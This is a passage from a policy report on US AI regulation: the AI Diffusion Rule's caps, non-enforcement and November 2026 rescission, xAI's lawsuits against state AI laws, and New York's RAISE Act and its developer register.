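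A buyer outside Tier 3 could import about 1,700 high-end chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's allowance. Data-centre operators could also apply for approved status. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sent to approved operators would not count towards the allowance either. But an approved operator based in Tier 1 could put no more than 25% of its computing power in Tier 2 countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American operator had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The rule therefore also restricted where American cloud companies could build.

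The control on model weights covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would rise if open models improved. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, so at first the control would have affected no existing model. It could also apply to models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls.

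### Arguments over the caps

Chipmakers, cloud companies and many of the countries in the middle tier opposed the rule. Nvidia and AMD argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips might turn to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI.

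The European Union objected that only ten of its 27 members were in Tier 1, which left countries such as Poland and Portugal with caps while Germany and France had none. A European Commission spokesperson said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits.

Opponents of the rule did not necessarily object to export controls in general. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), in comments filed a month before companies had to comply, called them an important tool for safeguarding national security. Complaints about the rule's complexity were hard to dismiss. Perkins Coie thought it contained arguably the most complex export controls BIS had ever issued.

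Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, defended the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI technology from foreign adversaries, as quoted in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. BIS also said a three-year plan would give industry some predictability.

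The case for capping the number of chips in friendly countries was that a ban on sales to China does little if a Chinese company can buy the same chips through an intermediary in a third country or rent computing power from a data centre there. A cap limits how much computing power Chinese companies can get through each country, even if officials cannot identify every suspicious customer. But it also restricts countries through which Chinese companies get little.

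Later events partly supported both sides. In November 2026 the Trump administration required licences for chips bound for five former Tier 2 countries because of the risk of diversion, which supports the Biden officials' claim that chips were leaking. But the requirement covered only five countries, whereas Biden's rule had covered more than a hundred. The chipmakers' prediction about Chinese suppliers remains untested, because the caps never limited anyone's purchases.

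### Two days before the deadline

The rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler instructed BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave much the same reasons as the rule's opponents, saying that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The press release announced a "rescission", but BIS still planned to publish a regulation formalising it.

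Many news reports described the rule as rescinded. Mondaq's legal briefing *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* was more precise, telling exporters that BIS had not yet formally revoked the rule but would not enforce it in the meantime.

This difference caused trouble because the Diffusion Rule had moved an older duty as well as adding new ones. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was located. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* explains that the Diffusion Rule put this duty in another section of the regulations, among the new worldwide requirements. When BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could conclude that the older duty had been suspended too.

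BIS corrected that reading only on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents had remained in force throughout. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia might have been receiving the best American chips for almost a year, although nobody knew how many. Trump administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

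The officials were probably right about the law. A careful exporter could have known that the older controls were unchanged, including those on companies with headquarters or parents in China, because the Mondaq briefing had said so in May 2025. But BIS had left room for an expensive mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes industry-wide confusion that could have led companies to break the law inadvertently. BIS pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations and told genuine data-centre operators that they could, for now, keep using chips they already had.

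A short list of the provisions that BIS was suspending, published with the May 2025 announcement, would have avoided most of this.

### A replacement that failed

In May 2025, Commerce had promised a new rule. The agenda reported by Export Compliance Daily included a proposed "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide", which BIS hoped to issue that August, and an entry for rescinding the Diffusion Rule. BIS had issued neither by the end of August.

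In late February 2026 the department sent a draft to the White House's regulatory review office, which circulates planned rules to other agencies before publication. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, a Bloomberg report, says it would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. In place of national caps, the draft had steps based on the size of the buyer's installation. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* gives the details, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

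- up to 1,000 chips, the exporter could get accelerated approval;
- above that, the exporter needed preliminary authorisation before it could apply for a licence, and the buyer had to disclose its business activities and allow American officials to inspect the site;
- at 200,000 or more chips owned by one organisation in one country, the buyer's government had to give security assurances, and the buyer had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

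The investment condition followed earlier deals for chips in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in those countries. Tom's Hardware calculated that applying the same terms elsewhere could have doubled a buyer's costs.

After the draft leaked, Commerce said on 5 March that it would not return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. But people familiar with the text told Reuters that the draft seemed quite burdensome too. On 13 March the review office's website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the draft, but no reason was listed. An administration official said discussions had only been preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to reconcile global dominance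 in AI with national security.

The draft's withdrawal left the Diffusion Rule on the books but unenforced for longer, though it halted no scheme because Commerce had never issued the draft. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, eighteen months after publication. BIS planned to rescind it by the end of the fiscal year in September, but missed that date too. Miller & Chevalier link the bureau's general slowness to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Non-enforcement probably also contributed to the delay, because it removed industry pressure to complete the rescission.

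### Formal rescission in November 2026

BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 22 months after publishing it. The rescission was part of a larger interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS wrote in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

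The country tiers, the caps, the scheme for approved data centres and the control on model weights are gone. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the change, notes that BIS also removed the definition of "model weights" from the export regulations. Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Manufacturers keep an exception for chips that they send abroad for development, production or storage, and BIS's rule on foreign-made chips still covers certain chips made with American technology, whatever their destination.

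Under the same document, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For those American recipients, the supplier sends BIS a monthly report instead. BIS can add more countries later.

A second licence requirement applies worldwide. It covers chips for any data centre that the exporter knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

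| Scheme | Where exporters needed a licence | How quantity mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide, with exceptions for Tier 1 and small orders | National caps of 790 million TPP in Tier 2 | Not enforced from May 2025; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| Draft rule, February 2026 | Worldwide | Steps at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300 chips | Withdrawn in March 2026, never issued |
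| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Five added countries, and data centres anywhere that serve restricted customers | 12 million TPP of access for restricted customers | In force |

The new limit is far below the old caps, though the two measure different things. Twelve million TPP is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At eight-bit precision, that much hardware would need more than two years at full use to perform 10^26 operations, so BIS is regulating more than the largest training runs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. Gayed calls the November rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That description fits countries such as Poland or India, which no longer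 face a cap, but not a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers.

WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the statutory power for everything in the rule. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS can reply that it is regulating the use of chips already subject to its controls. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

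BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February to continue.

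## Court challenges to registration duties

Opponents of a register can also ask a court to stop it. A US appeals court struck down federal registration of hobby drones in May 2017, seventeen months after it began, and Congress restored it that December. No American court has yet decided whether an AI registration duty is lawful. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. None of those laws requires registration, but the cases are the best available guide to how a suit against New York's register might go.

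A challenger can argue that the agency lacked authority to impose the registration duty or followed a faulty procedure. A challenger can also argue that the duty compels speech, that it burdens trade between states, or that federal law displaces it.

### Lack of authority: the drone register

An agency has only the powers that a legislature gives it, so a company can challenge a registration duty by showing that no statute authorises it or that a statute forbids it. If the challenge succeeds, a federal court can vacate the rule, which usually ends it for everyone, not just the challenger.

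The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long required aircraft to be registered, but it had never applied this requirement to model aircraft. From 1981 it offered hobbyists only voluntary safety guidance. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2012. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act provided that the agency "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", and defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft flown for recreation within the operator's sight.

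Small drones then became popular, safety incidents increased, and in December 2015 the FAA issued a registration rule anyway. Owners had to give their names and their postal and email addresses, pay $5, and mark each drone with a number from the FAA. Anyone who failed to register risked a fine and up to three years in prison. The rule took effect on 21 December, according to *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. Three days later John Taylor, a hobbyist and attorney from the Washington area, filed a challenge on his own behalf, as the law firm Katten recounts.

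The FAA argued that the old registration statute already covered every aircraft, so the agency was only ending its earlier choice not to enforce it. It also noted that the 2012 Act was meant to improve aviation safety. The court rejected both arguments. Judge Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (Kavanaugh, 2017), held that the rule created a new process, new fees and new penalties for people who had never had to deal with the FAA. Kavanaugh wrote that registration might well make flying safer, but that the Act's general safety aim could not override its express ban.

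An AI agency could also try the FAA's first argument by basing a new duty on an old statute, as the Biden administration did with the Defense Production Act. But that Act did not forbid rules about AI, so a challenger would have had a harder case than Taylor did.

The court vacated the rule only for model aircraft, so commercial operators still had to register. Taylor also challenged FAA limits on flying model aircraft around Washington, but he lost because he filed 125 days after the agency published them, and the legal deadline was 60 days. Section 336 may have barred those limits as well, but the court did not consider the question.

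After the ruling, Lawfare noted, the FAA still told owners on its website that they "need to register." An appeals court's decision normally takes effect only after the losing side has had time to seek a rehearing, so this did not necessarily defy the ruling. The court had not ordered refunds, but the FAA later let hobbyists apply to get their $5 back and have their records deleted.

Congress restored the register through the annual defence bill, which became law on 12 December 2017. Rupprecht Law, the website of a lawyer who had also challenged the rule, quotes the provision, under which the vacated rules "shall be restored to effect on the date of enactment of this Act." The FAA did not have to write a new rule or invite comments. The halt had lasted just under seven months. In 2018 Congress also repealed section 336.

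### Faulty procedure

An agency with ample authority can still lose in court because of how it made a rule. The challenger must show that the agency skipped a required step, such as consulting on a draft, or did not adequately explain its decision. Courts usually disregard an error that made no difference to the outcome.

The drone rule was open to the same objection, because the FAA had issued it without publishing a draft for comment. The agency said drones were spreading too quickly to wait. The court did not rule on whether the FAA could skip this step, because section 336 was enough to decide the case.

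A court can vacate a rule for faulty procedure, or leave it in force while the agency corrects the mistake. Either way, the agency can usually readopt the same duty after following the proper steps. A challenger may gain only a year or two, though that can be enough to defeat the duty if an election in the meantime brings in a government that opposes it.

Companies largely cannot use this ground against the chip export rules, which are exempt from both the usual rulemaking steps and the ordinary law on judicial review. A company that challenged BIS's power to issue the November 2026 remote access rule would therefore have to show that the rule was unconstitutional or that BIS had plainly exceeded its statute, which courts seldom accept.

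### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Someone challenging a registration duty must first show that it compels speech. The state must then justify the duty, and how strong the justification must be depends largely on what the state requires people to say. Courts generally let a state require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells if the burden is reasonable. They are much stricter when the business must express an opinion or repeat the state's view on a disputed question.

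On 13 November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued to block a New York law requiring social media platforms to warn users about possible harm to young people's mental health. The group objects to carrying the state's "preferred message", according to The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*. A federal judge had blocked a similar Colorado law a year earlier, and Colorado has appealed.

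xAI's suit against California is closer to a dispute over registration. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and argued that it violated free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that the judge found xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That was an early ruling and xAI could still prevail, but the law demands far more sensitive information than a list of names and addresses.

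Keeping filings confidential helps a state defend a registration duty, but courts can still strike the duty down. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private, but it collected far more names than it used, and donors had reason to fear exposure.

A simple form can also violate the First Amendment if people must complete it before they speak. An Ohio village required a permit to promote a cause door to door. The permit was free, and officials issued one to everyone who filled in the form. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2002, mainly because it burdened religious and anonymous political speech. The Court suggested that a rule confined to commercial sales might have survived.

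If a court finds that a registration duty violates the First Amendment, it can declare the duty invalid and forbid officials to enforce it. It may strike down only the unconstitutional clause if the rest of the law can work without it.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not obstruct such trade too heavily. A challenger can win by showing that a state law discriminates against businesses from other states. If the law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, the challenger must show that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

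xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct beyond its borders, because the state's law could apply to an AI system that affected even one resident, wherever the company had built it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* describes this claim and xAI's argument about excessive burdens. The Supreme Court made both arguments harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the affected pigs.

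A court that accepts the argument that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce can bar officials from enforcing it, either entirely or against business outside the state. A licence requirement that delayed a model's release nationwide would be more vulnerable to this challenge than a short registration form, which costs little to complete.

### Preemption and the Justice Department's task force

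Federal law overrides conflicting state law. To challenge a state registration duty on this ground, a challenger must identify a federal statute, or a valid regulation made under one, that displaces it. Congress may have expressly banned state rules or regulated the field so thoroughly that it left no room for them. A challenger can also show that a company cannot obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. The court can then block the state law to the extent of the conflict.

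On 11 December 2025, before Congress had passed a statute to displace state AI laws, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026. Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy of light national regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Bondi's memo listed interstate commerce and existing federal regulations among the possible grounds for a challenge, CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported.

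Neither the order nor the task force displaces any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts them with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW for *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that without action by Congress the president had "no free-standing authority" to challenge such laws. This somewhat overstates the case, because the federal government can still sue if a state law violates the Constitution.

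A ruling on driving licences shows that a preemption claim can be hard to win even when federal statutes exist. The United States sued New York over its Green Light Law, which lets people without legal immigration status get licences and restricts what the state shares with immigration officials. A judge dismissed the case in December 2025, and the government has appealed. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*, the judge held that possibly upsetting "federal enforcement priorities" was not enough for preemption.

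The executive order also required the Commerce Department to identify onerous state AI laws for the task force by 11 March 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, reported in June that the Justice Department was the only agency with that deadline to have met it. By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's case in Colorado, which was the department's first court action against a state AI law. In November the department announced a new task force to coordinate enforcement against people who use AI unlawfully. MeriTalk reports that it will absorb the department's "prior AI Task Force". It is unclear whether challenging state laws will remain a priority.

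### Which defects a legislature can repair

| Successful ground | Who could bring the duty back |
|---|---|
| No statutory authority | The legislature, by authorising the duty |
| Faulty procedure | The agency, by repeating the process correctly |
| Compelled speech | Nobody in the same form; the legislature could pass a narrower duty |
| Burden on interstate commerce | Congress, by permitting states to impose the duty, or the state, by reducing the burden |
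| Preemption | Congress, by changing the federal statute |

Kavanaugh noted in the drone case that Congress was "always free to repeal or amend" its ban, and seven months later Congress overrode the ruling with a few lines in an unrelated bill. Congress could not have done this if the court had found that the register violated free speech. Supporters of the register would then have needed a constitutional amendment, a different form of registration or a later court willing to overrule the decision.

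Restoring a duty that a court has struck down also depends on whether the legislature wants it. Congress agreed with the FAA that drones should be registered, but it had never voted for the AI reports that Biden's order required. A ruling that the executive branch lacked statutory authority to require those reports could therefore have ended them as surely as a constitutional ruling.

### Colorado: a stay that the parties agreed

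Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in 2024, would have required developers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would also have had to disclose their precautions to customers, the public and the state's attorney general. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April. It argued among other things that it would have to retrain or constrain Grok to fit Colorado's view of fairness. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it pushed companies to take race and sex into account while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

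The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gave the Justice Department a right to intervene once xAI had raised equal protection and the acting attorney general had certified the case as important. A challenge to a register that asks for names and addresses would be unlikely to include an equal protection claim. Without such a claim, the department would have to bring its own suit or advise the court without becoming a party.

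No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On 24 April the parties asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

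Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The lawsuit may have led legislators to act sooner, but they had other reasons to act. They had already postponed the law once, and xAI (2026) quoted Weiser in its complaint calling the law "really problematic" in August 2025.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the stay may keep the state from enforcing it. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts rules to implement the law to request its injunction, and the docket showed no request by 16 November. If xAI still has not filed one in January, companies will have legal duties that the attorney general cannot enforce. They will be safer than exporters were under the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, because a court order protects them, even after the stay ends, from enforcement over violations that occurred during it.

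### Minnesota: a late suit and an unexplained order

Minnesota's law prohibits companies from letting people use AI to turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. It does not create a register either. Legislators approved it by a combined 197 votes to one, and it became law in May 2026 with an effective date of 1 August.

xAI sued on 27 July, claiming that the ban was so broad that it violated free speech. Two days later it asked for an emergency order. To block a law before trial, a challenger normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm which a later judgment could not undo. The court also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

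On 31 July, District Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request for an emergency order. Frank reasoned in *Order* (Frank, 2026) that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited until three days before the law took effect, nearly three months after it was signed. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, again citing the delay and finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Frank did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

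xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals blocked enforcement while it considers the case. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* noted. News reports described the whole law as on hold. But xAI had asked Frank only to prevent enforcement against itself, so Minnesota may still be able to act against other companies.

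It is unclear how much delay now matters in that circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same appeals court refused to block another Minnesota law, on election deepfakes, because the challenger had waited 16 months. Three months is much shorter, and xAI disputed that it had delayed at all. The October order probably means that the judges did not consider three months too long, but it does not establish that the law xAI challenged is unconstitutional.

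### Could a developer defeat New York's register?

No company appears to have sued over the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. A developer that sued now would have waited more than eight months after the governor signed the final version. New York would cite Minnesota's case before Frank. The developer could answer that it could not have known exactly what the form required until the state opened its registration portal in November.

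Taylor's argument would not work against the Act itself, because New York's legislature created the duty, but it might work against a later expansion. If the state's DIGIT office added a description of a model's training methods to the form, for example, a developer could argue that this went beyond what legislators had authorised, or that DIGIT had in effect made a new rule without inviting comments. New York would probably answer that the Act gives DIGIT broad power over the form. A state court would probably decide the dispute, and if the state lost, legislators could reverse the result by amending the Act.

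The speech claim is weak against the present form because names, addresses and owners are uncontroversial facts, and California has so far been able to enforce a more intrusive disclosure law against xAI. A developer would have a better argument against the ban on operating a model before filing. If a model's answers count as speech, the ban resembles the Ohio village's permit requirement. New York would reply that it is regulating a commercial product, that DIGIT cannot reject a truthful and complete statement, and that the duty applies whatever the model says. The state probably has the stronger argument, though courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what AI models produce.

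New York's ownership question is somewhat more open to legal challenge, because it covers a private company's past investors as well as its present ones. Businesses have also fought a federal register of company owners in court. But New York has a more specific reason to ask, which is to find out who controls a small number of powerful models, and investors in an AI company are not much like donors to a political charity.

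Other parts of the RAISE Act are easier to attack as compelled speech. Large developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and writing these requires judgement as well as facts. New York could respond that, under the New York State Senate's text of the Act, developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. Even if a court struck down the publication duty, the register could survive.

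A developer could challenge New York's RAISE Act on interstate commerce grounds, arguing that the state is effectively regulating the whole country because nearly every large model is available there through the internet. The state would answer that it treats local and outside companies alike and requires little paperwork. Developers split the cost of oversight pro rata, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Because so few companies qualify, each share could be substantial, but for companies of this size it would have to be very large to outweigh the law's benefits.

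Preemption would fail for now, because Congress has not passed any of the bills that would displace state AI laws.

A developer would also struggle to show that filing the form would cause irreparable harm. Its best evidence might be the oversight fee, because states are generally immune from suits for money in federal court. A federal judge who found the register unconstitutional could stop future charges but could not order New York to refund fees already paid.

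## Changing a scheme through legislation: New York and federal preemption

New York created its register of AI developers in a compromise that weakened much of the rest of the law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without a register, and Governor Kathy Hochul then asked for a much milder law. The compromise she signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent and dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models, but it required large developers to register and pay a fee. Congress could still preempt the law but has not yet done so.

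### How New York amends a bill it has already passed

A legislature can amend a statute at any time, but amending it is easiest before it takes effect, while companies are still preparing to comply. Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law at this stage.

New York routinely changes legislation through chapter amendments. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, the governor signs the original bill, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes she wants. No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, but MultiState reports that no legislature has gone back on such a deal. Hochul has obtained changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

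The governor also largely controls the timing, because by custom legislators hold a bill until she asks for it. Hochul did not call for the RAISE Act until 8 December 2025, six months after it passed. This left the sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, less than two weeks to reach an agreement with her. According to IAPP, the bill would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year.

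Hochul replaced the whole bill with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Legislators thought that law was too weak, and City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if she would not compromise. She did compromise, and signed the bill on 19 December.

### What changed between June 2025 and March 2026

In December, Hochul signed the bill exactly as it had passed in June. Some accounts of the signing mixed this text with the changes still to come. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, for example, combined the June rules on who was covered with the lower penalties agreed in December. It also listed an annual independent audit, which legislators had removed before the bill passed.

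The table compares the June text, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the amendment. The middle column shows Hochul's opening proposal, which Lapowsky described in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

| | Passed June 2025, signed unchanged in December | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amendment, signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
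| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
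| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration and fee | None | None reported | Both |
| Start | 90 days after signing | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

Because the amendment switched from computing costs to revenue, a company that trains large models without earning revenue does not have to register. The June text would have covered such a company in full. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company thought to be in this position. The amendment also left out models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one). Legislators had included them partly so that the law would reach the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

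In some respects the amendment covers more companies. Except for distilled models, the June text counted a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A run of that size takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. If prices fell by a third, the same run would cost less than $100 million, and the model would not meet the June definition.

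The amendment has no cost test, so every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. But the clause on the Attorney General's penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would apparently face no penalty under the Act.

The ban covered models whose release would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers did not need the state's permission to release a model, so this was not licensing, but the Attorney General could have sued over a release. Under the amendment, the state can instead penalize a large developer that breaks the safety framework it has published. A developer could still be penalized for releasing a model that failed its tests if it had promised not to, but each developer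 decides whether to make that promise.

The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it now applies to fewer of them. The June text covered the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that this could be read to include even a very small increase. Under the amendment, a developer must report a theft only if it leads to death, injury, or a catastrophe as defined in the Act. The change makes the rule easier to follow, but the state may not learn of a theft until it has caused harm.

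### Eight days under the original law

The legislature did not finish the amendment before the June text was due to take effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists that text as in force from 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. At least on paper, New York banned the release of dangerous models for eight days, with a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation.

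Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, expected enforcement to begin that spring. But Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that he did not think anyone in state government was treating the March date as real. Companies were in a similar position to exporters under the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, except that New York had not formally announced that it would not enforce its law. If the deal had collapsed, companies would have had to comply with the stricter law. Atleson thought adjusting would not be too difficult because the signed Act was "not that different" from California's law, which developers already had to follow.

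### Where the register came from

The amendment created both the registration duty and the fee. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California has no equivalent filing, and MultiState did not find the fee in any earlier version of New York's bill. The fee was part of the deal by the day Hochul signed the original Act, when Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers would have to pay to register.

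An early draft included a different filing duty, which would have required a company to send its safety protocol to the state's homeland security division before starting a training run that would make it a large developer. The New York State Senate's text of that draft also required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed all three provisions before the June vote. The state would have learned from the early filings about new companies with no revenue, which the present register does not cover.

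It is unclear who proposed the register, but the sponsors seem more likely than Hochul, whose opening proposal closely followed California's law. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors listed an office funded by developers' fees among their gains over California's law. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul's own announcement also promoted the office.

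The register probably exists largely because of how New York chose to fund the office. If developers share the office's costs, it has to know who they are and where to send the bill. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the Department of Financial Services would take an approach much closer to banking supervision and would likely enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously.

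The office can also write rules, a power California did not give the agency in charge of its law. The sponsors gave up a strict limit on what developers could release and got a regulator that can later add to developers' reporting duties. That could be a good trade for supporters of regulation if the department uses its powers, but a future governor could appoint someone who does not use them.

### Who pressed for what

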